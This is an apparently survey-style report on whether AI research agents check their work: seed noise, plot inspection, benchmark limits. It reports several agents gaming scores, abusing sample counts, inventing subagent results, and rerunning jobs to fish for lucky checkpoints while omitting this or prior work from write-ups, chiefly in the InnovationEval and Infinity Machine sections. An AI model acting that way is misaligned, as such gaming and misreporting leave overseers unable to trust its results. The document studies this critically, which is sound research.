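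Agents can also build on a good result that isn't real. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs from agents that were trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the experiments that the agents read as improvements beat the best result so far, but later experiments built on 91% of these claimed improvements. In a hardware design benchmark, 29% of the claimed improvements were real. Agents there built on 52% of the claimed improvements and 60% of the experiments they considered failures, so they weren't simply choosing the experiments they judged successful.

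### When agents did stop and investigate

In their two case studies, Kirgis and colleagues saw agents start with marketable claims and drop them in favour of negative results as the evidence came in. Seven of the 11 people who gave predictions had expected the agents to cherry-pick. The researchers also found five instances in which subagents, to which the main agent had delegated part of the work, invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five before the final draft, but it had explicit instructions to double-check the subagents' work, so the study doesn't show whether it would have done so unasked.

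Other agents sometimes kept invalid numbers out of their reports. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents stop an analysis when a required condition fails. Experts read the reports from 32 cases in which the agent had taken the wrong route. In 17, the agent drew a conclusion that the failed condition ruled out. In the other 15, it left out the invalid number or used an acceptable substitute.

Some agents reported faults that nobody had asked them to look for. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a project in which agents tried to improve on published records, one agent noticed that two benchmark files were identical, and two others reported that the checking program they were given was unfinished and crashed. Agents in the project also gamed their scores in four incidents. In two of these, the agents described the exploit in their notes or final messages before the operator found it in the scores,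 so the operator could have caught it earlier by reading what they wrote.

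## Do agents separate a real gain from random variation?

A score of 99% on chest X-rays can make an engineer suspicious, but an improvement from 90.0% to 90.5% rarely will. Many real gains are this small, and so are many that come only from a new random seed. To tell them apart, the engineer needs to know how much the score varies when only the seed changes.

### How much a score moves by chance

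Suppose the X-ray team trains one recipe with five seeds and gets accuracies of 89%, 90%, 90%, 90% and 91%. The mean is 90%. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run falls from the mean, is

*s* = √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − mean)² / (*n* − 1)) = √(2/4) ≈ 0.71 points

The mean of several runs is steadier than a single run, because lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel out. The standard error measures how much the mean would vary if the team repeated the whole set of runs:

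SE = *s*/√*n* = 0.71/√5 ≈ 0.32 points

Suppose a second recipe has the same spread and averages 90.5% over five runs. Both means are noisy, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.32, or about 0.45 points. The half-point gain is barely larger than this error, and two equally good recipes would differ by at least half a point about 30% of the time. Small gains take many runs to confirm, because halving the standard error requires four times as many.

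Trying many changes and keeping the best makes the problem worse, as the luckiest of the fifty equally good X-ray models showed. The table shows how far, on average, the best score from several useless changes exceeds the true mean, assuming the team trains each version once and the noise is independent and bell-shaped.

| Useless changes tried | Expected lead of the best one | In the X-ray example |
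|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 standard deviations | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 1.87 standard deviations | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 standard deviations | 1.8 points |

If the team retrains the winner with new seeds, its expected lead drops to zero. Karpathy's *autoresearch* loop keeps every change that improved the score in one run. An agent that works this way can accumulate lucky results overnight unless it has to retest them.

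### A problem people had first

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, found early on that results vary with the random seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated cheetah ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages with a statistical test. It gave *p* = 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence of a real difference, although both groups used the same method.

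A single split shows that such a false difference can occur, but not how often. *GEP-PG* (2018) describes 1,000 random comparisons using another learning method and 20 runs per group. On one simple task, a standard t-test never found a false difference, and a second test found one in at most 5.1% of comparisons. At the time, most of the field used five seeds or fewer.

Some researchers took advantage of random variation between runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases included a search for the best seed. Henderson and colleagues add that it was not uncommon to report only the top few of several runs. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can also do this without realising it when they choose which seeds to report. The public code and papers used to train models probably include these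 practices as well as the warnings.

The problem came back with reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem before answering. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examined scores on AIME'24, a mathematics test with only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. The seed here affects how the finished model samples its answers, so researchers can measure the noise without retraining. They ran nine models 20 times each and found that accuracy varied by 5 to 15 points across seeds. About this much variation is expected, because a model with a 30% chance of solving each question has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or 8.4 points, on a single run. Averaging ten runs, the minimum the researchers recommend, cuts this to 2.6 points.

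They also retested small models that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning. On AIME'24, the gains fell entirely within the original model's variation. Some of the earlier papers had averaged 16 or more attempts at each question, so a shortage of runs can't explain every discrepancy. Software and hardware also affected scores. One model's score changed by up to 8 points between computing clusters. Models trained with reinforcement learning also did much worse on the newer AIME'25. Running more seeds on AIME'24 could not have revealed this, because it only makes the score on the same 30 questions more precise.

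Agents' own scores are also noisy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents built on three open models ten times each on 500 software tasks. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. It varied even at a setting that should, in theory, make a model give the same answer every time.

### An experiment where agents had to deal with noise

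Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, gives detailed evidence on how agents handle seed noise. The company, which trains AI models and builds tools for automated research, made 153 runs with 18 models on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a validation loss below 3.28 in as few steps as possible. A step is one update to the model's parameters.

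In this version of the contest, competitors may change the optimizer and related settings but not the data or the model's design. The agents began with a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and they knew that a better one existed. The best human entry needed 2,600 steps. Each agent had eight H200 processors for up to about eight days, no internet access, and instructions never to stop or ask for input.

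To claim a record, an agent runs a script that trains its recipe eight times on seeds the agent can't change. A checking program accepts the claim only if the mean loss is below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 under the target of 3.28. With that margin, a recipe has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck alone.

The rule is strict because agents in earlier runs abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. An agent that can keep adding runs until the mean passes gets another chance with each one. For example, checking a test with a 5% false alarm rate after each of ten equal batches raises that rate to about 19%. Requiring exactly eight runs removes the extra chances, and fixing the seeds stops an agent from drawing a new set after an unlucky one. Under this stricter standard, the starting recipe needs 3,290 steps, 40 more than the contest's leaderboard requires.

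The instructions gave a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves instead of relying on this estimate. In 42, they also discovered that the loss changes even when the same recipe is rerun with the same seed, because calculations on graphics processors aren't perfectly repeatable. Prime Intellect had deliberately left this out of the instructions.

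Only running one seed twice counts as a tacit check, because nobody had suggested it. The instructions mentioned both the noise and the significance test, which gave the agents a reason to think about random variation. The agents that accepted the estimate erred on the safe side, since overestimating the noise leads to discarding small real gains rather than accepting false ones.

The runs that measured the noise were concentrated near the top of the results. This doesn't prove that measuring it helped, because a strong model may be better at everything. The top runs also had more time. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about 24 hours, and continued the most promising. The best run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lasted 8.7 days, while the best runs by two weaker models each lasted 0.6 days.

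Counting such checks from logs is also error-prone. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiment, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude reported that a rival agent, Codex, had never confirmed a result with several seeds. Codex had done so, but Claude missed the runs because their file names ended differently.

### What the acceptance rule implies

The published rule makes it possible to estimate the seed noise. The figures that follow are calculations from that rule, not measurements. A one-in-a-thousand chance corresponds to 3.09 standard errors, so the standard deviation of a single run's loss is about

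σ = 0.00141 × √8 / 3.09 ≈ 0.0013

If an agent tried 20 worthless changes and ran each once, the best would look about 0.0024 better than it was (1.87 standard deviations of 0.0013), well over the margin of 0.00141. Suppose all 20 recipes had a true loss of 3.28 and the rule required only one run below 3.27859. Each recipe would have about a 14% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be 95%. If the rule instead required the mean of eight runs to be below 3.27859, the chance that at least one passed would be about 2%.

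Noise can also hide a real gain. Suppose a change truly lowers the loss by 0.001, and the agent compares the old and new recipes on different seeds. The better recipe would look worse about 29% of the time with one run of each, 17% with three runs of each, and 6% with eight. An agent that abandons an idea after one disappointing run will therefore discard many useful ideas.

Agents that discovered the same-seed variation found a cheaper way to compare recipes. It is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so if a seed is lucky for one recipe and just as lucky for a slightly changed one, most of the luck cancels when both run on that seed. If ρ is the correlation between the two losses, the standard deviation of their difference is

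σ√(2(1 − ρ))

If two recipes' scores have a correlation of 0.9 when they share seeds, one shared-seed comparison is as precise as ten comparisons on unrelated seeds. Several models redesigned their screening of new ideas to use shared seeds. Sharing seeds helps less when a change is so large that the two recipes no longer respond to a seed in the same way.

When training takes little compute, an evaluator can use more runs to reduce random variation in the score. In the image-recognition contest described in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, each solution's score comes from 200 runs, which reduces the standard error to about 7% of a single run's standard deviation.

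### How agents treated borderline and negative results

Almost every model in the August experiment found the same winning ideas, all similar to methods already in the literature. According to Prime Intellect, stronger and weaker models differed in how they ran and interpreted their experiments. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one seed and discarded small gains that could not pass the eight-run test alone. They also treated their own crashes as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice dropped row normalization, a useful method, because of bugs in its own scaling code.

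Stronger models retested borderline results on three seeds and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. After adding a new component, they removed the old ones one at a time and dropped any that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new normalization method made them useless. These models also went back to failed ideas when the recipe changed. Claude Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tuned. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

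This is a marked improvement on the May experiment, where Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs. Prime Intellect found that those agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. One thorough round of removing harmful components improved the record by about 20 steps. The company thanks Keller Jordan, who created the contest, for reminding it early on to check the noise and prune the recipes, so at that stage a person was still prompting these checks.

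A fair negative result can take a lot of work. In one of Kimi K3's logs, its first attempt with SOAP, an existing optimizer, ended with a loss of 4.79, against about 3.31 for the baseline. Kimi built a small artificial problem and found that SOAP's corrections were almost at right angles to the correct direction. After Kimi fixed the bug, the loss fell to 3.57, and it rejected the method. The remaining gap of about 0.26 is far too large to be seed noise, but it is evidence only against Kimi's version of SOAP. The record recipe in the May experiment used SOAP for some parts of the network.

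Fable 5 finished at 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Opus 5 reached 2,920, Kimi K3 2,930, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,042 and GPT-5.5 3,234. These are each model's best run, and runs of the same model vary. Two runs of one model were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours of agent time. If that is a typical difference, the standard deviation is about 48 steps, and the best of three runs should beat the model's average by about 40. Fable 5's lead is much larger than this, but the order of models a few dozen steps apart may be due to luck.

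### InnovationEval

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol behaved very differently in InnovationEval, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Owen and Bye describe the task as inventing a new post-training technique that beats a strong existing baseline. Post-training is the stage that improves a language model after it has learned from a large body of text. Each agent had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour).

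The evaluators compared the agents' inventions with SDPO, a method developed by people that neither model had seen. In common forms of reinforcement learning for language models, the model gets little more than a low score when it fails a programming task. SDPO, described in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), also shows the model the feedback, such as an error message, and recalculates how likely the model would now be to write each part of its original answer. It then trains the model towards these new probabilities.

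On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower and apparently copied earlier methods. The figure dropped to 15% when the evaluators compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part that fell within the task. According to Owen and Bye, Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both knowingly inflated their results with nearly identical reruns. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). In their write-ups, Fable 5 disclosed the reruns for only some of the metrics, and Sol did not disclose them at all. Both explained their new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, but say it is unclear how far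 they reflect deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

Both models therefore ran a check but ignored its result, and Sol also did not report it. Reporting the reruns would have made them fairly harmless. A reader who knows that a score is the best of 20, and how widely the 20 varied, can estimate how much of it is luck. Without that information, the reader can't tell the inflated score from an ordinary result.

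Newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, although their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which it never mentioned in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several negative results. People had already shown that the method could work, so those results probably came from a flaw in the implementation or settings, and the agent mistook them for evidence against the method. Weaker models had made the same mistake in the nanoGPT runs.

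### Why the same models behaved differently

Lack of knowledge can't explain the contrast, since Fable 5 and Sol were tested in both experiments and recognised in InnovationEval that reruns would inflate their scores. The best models also don't seem to lack experimental skill in general. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments and interpreted the results while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert attempt to reach the same score. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the advantage is 1.15 to 4.37 times), and the test measures efficiency, not honest reporting.

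The two experiments rewarded different behaviour.

| | NanoGPT speedrun | InnovationEval |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a fixed loss in fewer steps | Invent a technique that beats a strong baseline |
| Available progress | Many small gains from familiar ideas | Very little for either model |
| Value of a lucky run | None unless the eight-run mean also passes | A checkpoint with a better score |
| Evidence for a claim | Source code and all eight losses | The agent's results and write-up |
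| When inflation comes to light | Before a record counts | When people check the results and transcripts |

The acceptance rule is probably the most important difference. In the speedrun, an agent that mistakes luck for progress wastes days building on a useless change and then fails the eight-run test, so it benefits from measuring the noise well. In InnovationEval, Fable 5's remark about better checkpoints suggests that a lucky checkpoint could raise its score, in which case an agent could use its understanding of the noise to score higher.

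The history of the speedrun supports this explanation. When the rules were looser, some agents manipulated the number of samples on much the same task. Under the stricter rules, an independent monitor found no cheating in hundreds of hourly reports. The comparison is imperfect because the models had also changed, and Prime Intellect expected the best of them to behave well anyway. In a log from the May experiment, which also had a statistical threshold, Claude Opus 4.7 dismissed a rerun with a new seed as a "lottery".

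The tasks may also explain part of the difference. A speedrun agent that runs out of large ideas can still look for a real gain of ten steps. In InnovationEval, both models turned to reruns when they were struggling to make progress, and honest work might have left them with no gain to report. None of the speedrun agents invented a fundamentally new method either, but they could make progress without one.

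A shortage of compute is a less likely cause. Fable 5's best speedrun had eight GPUs for 8.7 days, or about 1,670 GPU-hours, little more than half of its InnovationEval budget. Single runs may have needed more compute in InnovationEval, making it harder to average over many seeds. But both models spent part of their budget on nearly identical reruns, whose scores they could have averaged instead of looking for the best one.

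Changing only the speedrun's rule, so that a record depended on the best single run, would help separate these explanations. If Fable 5 then began rerunning old recipes with new seeds, the rule would be the likely explanation. If it kept averaging its runs, the lack of honest progress in InnovationEval would be the better explanation.

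## Do agents look at their data and plots?

Running more seeds makes a score more precise, but very different faults can still produce the same score. Practitioners often tell these faults apart by drawing a plot.

### What a plot shows that an average hides

Suppose a model estimates patients' ages from 1,000 chest X-rays. Its mean error is 3.85 years, and the team had hoped for less than 5. An engineer then plots each estimate against the age in the hospital's records. Most points lie near the diagonal, where the two agree, but 50 of them form a vertical line at exactly 50 years. One clinic's software had entered "50" wherever a birth date was missing. The model is off by 3 years on average for the other 950 patients and by 20 years for these, so the mean error is

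(950 × 3 + 50 × 20) / 1,000 = 3.85 years

The false ages raise the average by less than a year, so someone who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect them.

Other faults have recognisable shapes. If a forecast follows the true curve one day late, the code may have shifted the time axis. If a tight cluster of "healthy" X-rays sits among the sick ones, one hospital may have mislabelled its patients. A loss that drops almost to zero within minutes on a hard problem suggests the model has access to the answers.

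People also miss what a plot would show them. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) describes an experiment by Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher in which students analysed data that formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Students with a specific hypothesis to test were much less likely to notice it than students who explored freely. Like the students with a hypothesis, agents usually have a specific task.

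### Agents that track fruit flies

Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, studied how agents inspect their own work. In the research they chose, scientists use light to control selected neurons in fruit flies and measure how the flies' walking changes. The analysis has seven stages:

1. Find every fly in a video and follow it from frame to frame.
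2. Convert the positions from pixels to millimetres.
3. Locate 21 points on each fly's body.
4. Calculate features of its movement, such as speed.
5. Classify whether it is walking forward.
6. Divide each leg's motion into steps through the air and contact with the ground.
7. Test whether the light changed how long the legs stay on the ground.

The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and the Terminus-2 scaffold with each of those models. Each agent had three runs per stage. For the tracking stage, the agents wrote their programs using three videos, and the researchers tested the programs on 44.

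No agent passed the tracking stage in any of 12 runs. The stage had no correct answers to compare against and no score to improve, so the agents had to judge their own output. A scientist would draw the tracked positions over the video and look at the result. Viewing the results this way is a tacit check, because the prompt recommended examining their "statistical properties" but didn't mention viewing them.

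Claude Code and Codex can open images, and they did so more often in tracking than in any other stage. In one run, though, Claude Code never looked at its output. In the frames the researchers examined, the position its program gave for every fly it found was off-centre, and the program often reported flies where there were none.

Looking rarely helped the others. Horstmann and colleagues grouped consecutive image views that addressed the same question and classified each group by hand.

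| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Improved | The image exposed a fault, and the agent fixed it |
| Neutral | There was no fault to find |
| Mistargeted | The image could not answer the agent's question |
| Latent miss | The image showed a fault, but the agent overlooked or misread it |
| Dismissed | The agent saw the fault and explained it away as harmless |

The last three outcomes were all common, and together they outnumbered improvements in every task where agents opened images. A dismissed fault counts as an ignored check. A latent miss is harder to classify, because the agent made the check but got no warning from it. Someone counting image views in the log would record it as a check done properly.

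In one latent miss, Claude Code correctly suspected that its model always put the head at the same end of the image, whichever way the fly was facing. The agent opened two test images to check, but wrongly decided that the fly in the second was pointing down, and it also mixed up the colours of the leg markers.

In another case, Codex tried to rotate its images so that every fly stood upright, but a bug left the flies tilted. Codex noticed the tilt, attributed it to the wings and changed how it detected the body. The next image was no better, but Codex called the result acceptable and started training. Horstmann and colleagues count this as a failure to see the fault, though it is close to seeing the fault and dismissing it.

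The agents also had trouble telling which of their attempts was best. Of the eight tracking runs that went through several versions, six did not submit their best version, and four submitted one that was worse than their first. The agents did much better at locating points on the body, where they had labeled images and a target score. All 11 of those runs with several versions improved on the first, and nine submitted their best. This suggests that agents iterate better when they can rank their attempts by a score than when they have to judge them by eye, though the two stages may also differ in difficulty.

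Better tracking alone would not have fixed the full analysis. When the researchers gave the agents' complete pipelines the correct fly positions, the final statistical test still failed in every run.

### How much does access to images help?

Opus 4.6 did no worse in Terminus-2, which doesn't let a model open images, than in Claude Code. Its average tracking score was 0.044 in Terminus-2 and 0.017 in Claude Code (a pass is 1). It also passed the leg-motion stage in two of three runs in Terminus-2 and in none in Claude Code. The scaffolds differ in other ways and three runs are few, but these results give no sign that the agents failed for lack of access to images.

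*DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of 641 data science problems, ran three models with and without images of the plots their code produced, changing nothing else. Two other language models graded the work. Images raised the average score in all 12 combinations of model and problem type, by 2.04% to 11.30%. The largest gain was on computer vision problems, where the score of a small model, Qwen3-VL-30B, rose from 4.07 to 4.53. For comparison, the best agent in the study averaged 8.16 over all problems.

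These gains are modest and uncertain. The 90% confidence interval was clearly above zero in only two of the 12 combinations, but all 12 showed gains, which would be surprising if luck were the only cause. In the logs, images also changed what a model did next. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast adjusted how it separated handwritten digits after looking at diagnostic plots.

### Answers that don't need the data

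Agents can sometimes answer questions about a dataset without opening it, so a correct answer doesn't always show that the agent looked at the data. In DSGym, Nie and colleagues withheld the data files from agents on three data analysis benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 86.8% on DAEval, but by only 40.5% on QRData and 44.4% on DiscoveryBench. When the agents still answered correctly, they may have remembered the answers, relied on general knowledge or picked up patterns in the questions.

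To fix this, Nie and colleagues removed the questions that at least three of five models could answer without the files. On QRData, the models' accuracy then fell by up to about 21%. The filtered tasks better test whether agents use data, but not whether they look at plots, because DSGym leaves out tasks centred on visualisation.

DSGym also includes prediction contests from the machine learning competition website Kaggle. On the harder ones, GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting submitted valid predictions 85.7% of the time but beat the median entrant only 14.3% of the time. No other model beat the median entrant more often. Nie and colleagues describe agents that fell back on a baseline built from the median instead of modelling the images. A program that gives the same median answer for every image can produce a valid, scored submission without the program or the agent opening any of the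 images.

The researchers attribute this bias towards simple solutions partly to the models' preferences and partly to missing libraries, time limits and outdated commands. A person might have returned to the original plan after fixing the software, but the agents tended to abandon it.

### Plausible results in astrophysics

Agents can also produce all the right plots and still miss what is wrong. Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source research system, on 18 astrophysics tasks in *Plausible but Wrong*. Four of these were research problems, each run up to five times. In one, the agent had to estimate the mass and concentration of the dark matter around a galaxy from its rotation. The prompt required a plot of the fit and a contour plot, which shows the combinations of mass and concentration that are consistent with the data.

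The five runs gave masses that differed by a factor of about 800, and none was close to the published value. Three gave physically implausible concentrations. In one run, the agent noted that its contours were elongated, a sign that the data could not separate mass from concentration, but the agent did not warn in any run that its estimates were unreliable.

In a second problem, the agent used supernova data to estimate how fast the universe is expanding. Rawat and Flek explain that these data can't determine the rate without an independent measure of distance, and that the agent's answer reflected only the range it had assumed at the start. They also criticise the agent for estimating the rate at all, which seems unfair, since their prompt asked for it. The fairer criticism is that no run mentioned that the data couldn't determine the rate.

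The other 14 tasks were shorter calculations. Without the software's documentation, the agent set up the calculation properly but got a wrong curve in about 47% of runs. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, so this rate is a poor guide to current agents. But a related weakness persists. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) examined 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra and found that most failures did not come from mistakes in physics. One typical cause was circular self-verification, in which the agent's test relies on the same wrong assumption as its result, so a plot drawn under that assumption will look right.

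### Making a model look

An agent can save a plot without looking at it. *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025) extends the CMBAgent system so that a model has to look at each plot it produces. For each plot, GPT-4o writes a list of what the plot should show. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, compares the plot with the list without seeing the code. If the plot doesn't match the list, another agent looks for the fault.

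One task was to plot how the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, varies at different angular scales. According to the list, the curve's first peak should be at about 220 on the horizontal axis. In the plot, the peak was near 900 and much too tall. The debugging agent then found that the code applied a scaling factor twice.

On ten tasks that required replacing a wrong model of some data with a better one, this system succeeded on the first attempt 70% to 80% of the time. A version that used code and text succeeded 40% to 50% of the time, and a code-only version 20% to 30%. The researchers built both the system and the tasks, and there were only ten tasks. But GPT-4o is an old model, so models have had the knowledge needed to write useful expectations for some time. The new scaffold made the system write down its expectations and respond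 when the plot didn't match them.

The AI Scientist v2, which sometimes reported perfect scores on data it had made up, has a vision-language model check its plots. The system saves its losses and other metrics and draws plots from those files, according to *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025). The vision-language model rejects an experiment if it finds problems such as unclear labels, missing legends or misleading plots. When the system writes its paper, the model also looks for duplicate figures and for captions that don't match their figures.

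Most of these checks concern presentation, though a ban on misleading plots could catch a deeper fault. The system also considers how training progressed when it chooses which experiment to develop. But the vision-language model gets plots of results but not the examples behind them, so it would probably accept a tidy curve from the wrong dataset. One of the system's papers met a workshop's acceptance standard, and when Yamada and colleagues read it themselves, they found inaccurate captions and possible overlap between datasets.

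### Perception or the decision to look?

Posit, a company that makes data science software, has tested perception more directly by having models draw a plot and then describe it. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) secretly altered well-known datasets, including one in which cars with more horsepower then appeared to use less fuel. The models drew the plot correctly but described the usual relationship, the opposite of what the plot showed.

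This happened even though the models could read plots. *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026) found that models correctly described plots with neutral labels 85% to 100% of the time. In one log, a second copy of the model was told to ignore the labels and described an altered plot correctly. The main model received that description and still reported the relationship it expected.

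Newer models are much better at this. In June, Posit (2026) reported that the best score on the altered datasets had risen from 9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 73% (Claude Fable 5). In July, Posit (2026) published a harder test with subtle, realistic faults, such as a stuck sensor or a few points that lie exactly on a line because someone filled in missing values. The plot showing the fault appears during an ordinary analysis. A model gets full credit for mentioning the fault unprompted and half credit for mentioning it when asked what it sees.

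The best score was 16%, by Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Models reliably pointed out slightly more obvious versions of the same faults, so Posit thinks they failed to see the subtle ones, not that they saw them but didn't mention them. They also noticed fewer faults when they had added an unrequested fitted line to the plot. Posit believes human data scientists would do better but gives no human scores. Models' perception may have improved since then. The page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists Chartography, a test of reading professional charts, on which Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 only 46.2%.

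Access to images is therefore the smallest of the three obstacles, but perception is still a serious one when the fault is subtle. The decision to look matters less than one might expect, because agents often check their work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents began some kind of check after 99.5% of their complete solutions. They still missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they detected. The tasks were on the command line, so the result may not apply to plots, but the fly-tracking agents had the same trouble turning a check into a correction.

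Above all, agents seem to lack a clear idea, before they look, of what the image should show. The system built by Gandhi and colleagues supplies that idea for faults that a model can anticipate, such as a peak in the wrong place. It is less likely to help with a stuck sensor or a clinic that enters "50" for every missing age, because nobody would think to list those faults in advance.

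## Why can a benchmark score hide a missing check?

Most published comparisons of ML agents come from benchmarks, which give every agent the same tasks and score the results automatically. The score usually reflects the finished model, not how the agent made it, so a careful agent and a careless one can get the same score. A benchmark's designers also do much of the checking before any agent starts.

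### Two benchmarks from 2024

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions, chosen by hand from 586 candidates, into tests for agents. The agent gets a description, a dataset and 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. A grading program compares the predictions with answers the agent has never seen and works out where the score would have placed on the competition's human leaderboard. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 40% if the competition had fewer than 250 teams, and in the top 10% if it had at least 1,000. The benchmark's main score is the share of attempts that win any medal.

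The best system in the original study, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. With eight attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions. Achieving the second rate in practice would require picking out the winning attempt afterwards, which an engineer can't do without the test answers.

*RE-Bench*, also from 2024, compares agents directly with people. Wijk, Lin and colleagues built seven research engineering tasks, such as making a piece of code for graphics processors run faster. Every participant gets a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 processors and a way to score progress. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, scoring above zero in 82% and matching or beating the researchers' own strong solution in 24%.

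With two hours in total for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts narrowly led with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32. Each score is the best result from all the attempts that fit into the total time, so 32 hours can mean four experts working for eight hours each. Most agent solutions scored close to zero, but agents submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as people and occasionally found a very good one. The scores fairly measure what agents can achieve when a reliable scorer picks the best attempt. They are much less informative about how often agents catch their own mistakes, because a failed attempt affects the score only by using up time.

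### What the organisers do for the agent

Before an agent starts an MLE-bench task, people have set the test cases aside, chosen the metric and hidden the answers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their competitions have clean, well-documented data and clear metrics, whereas real AI research often involves working out the dataset and the metric. The table shows who makes some of the usual checks and what an agent would lose by skipping them.

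| Check | Who makes it in MLE-bench | Effect on the medal if the agent skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the final test answers out of training | The organisers | None, since the agent doesn't have the answers |
| Choose a suitable metric | The organisers | None |
| Compare the result with other methods | The organisers, through the human leaderboard | None |
| Keep the agent's own validation set clean | The agent | Harmful if a false score makes it submit the wrong version |
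| Find out whether a gain was luck | The agent | Harmful if luck decides which version it submits |
| Ask when each column becomes known | Possibly nobody | None, or even a gain, if the test file has the same column |
| Describe the work honestly | Nobody | None |

A benchmark can penalise a good habit, as the hospital records show. If someone made a competition from finished records, the test data would also include each patient's length of stay. An agent that used this column to predict deaths would rank above one that left it out because no hospital knows the length of stay at admission.

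MLE-bench captured one skipped check directly. Agents had a tool that tested whether their submission file was valid, and the prompts encouraged them to use it as often as they liked. The o1-preview system submitted a file in 98.4% of attempts but a valid one in only 82.8%, so in roughly one attempt in six it submitted a file that the tool would have rejected. Chan and colleagues confirmed from the transcripts that agents didn't always use the tool. The medal rate counts these invalid submissions the same as valid ones that didn't earn a medal.

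### Where the scores stand

*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* reports that the best medal rate on MLE-bench rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026. The maintainers then paused new submissions, so the official table has no entries for the strongest models of late 2026. The developer warlockee (2026) submitted results anyway in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, which dates the pause notice to 24 April.

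The maintainers wanted fair and comparable results. Some systems searched the web while they worked, and could have found the winning solution to the competition they were attempting. Others came with knowledge collected from competition websites, and their developers often didn't say whether it covered the test tasks. Participants had also complained that some entries used test results to guide their search. The maintainers had moved two such systems to a separate table, but one participant who read the published code concluded that systems still on the main table did the same. Only 15 of the 28 main entries had released complete code, and some entries used up to seven times as much computing power as others.

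warlockee's system, Orze, won medals in 20 of the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite, an easier subset of MLE-bench, for a score of 90.9%. Another system, Disarray, got the same score, but the maintainers list it separately because it used feedback from the test set. warlockee states that Orze received no such feedback, but readers can't tell that from the score. The Orze result also comes from a single run and leaves out a taxi-fare competition in which the grader awarded no medal, which warlockee blames on a fault in the grader.

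### Validation scores that keep rising

An agent that follows the rules never sees the test scores, so it must choose between versions of its program by validation score. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this lowers agents' results on the 22 Lite competitions. The agents scored each version by five-fold cross-validation. The program divides the labeled data into five parts and trains five times, each time testing on a different part left out of training, then averages the five scores. At the end, the agent submits the version with the highest average.

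Across an average of 20 runs of each task, the medal rate implied by AIDE's validation scores kept rising over 24 hours. The rate it would have earned on the test set levelled off and then fell slightly. Someone who watched only the validation scores would have thought the extra hours were improving the agent's test performance.

To find out where the loss occurred, Toledo and colleagues let the agents use test scores, first only to choose the final version and then throughout the search.

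| How the agent searched | Rise in medal rate with test scores throughout | Share of the rise from the final choice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search that also explores weaker versions | 9.4 points | All |
| Evolutionary search that combines versions | 12.4 points | All |
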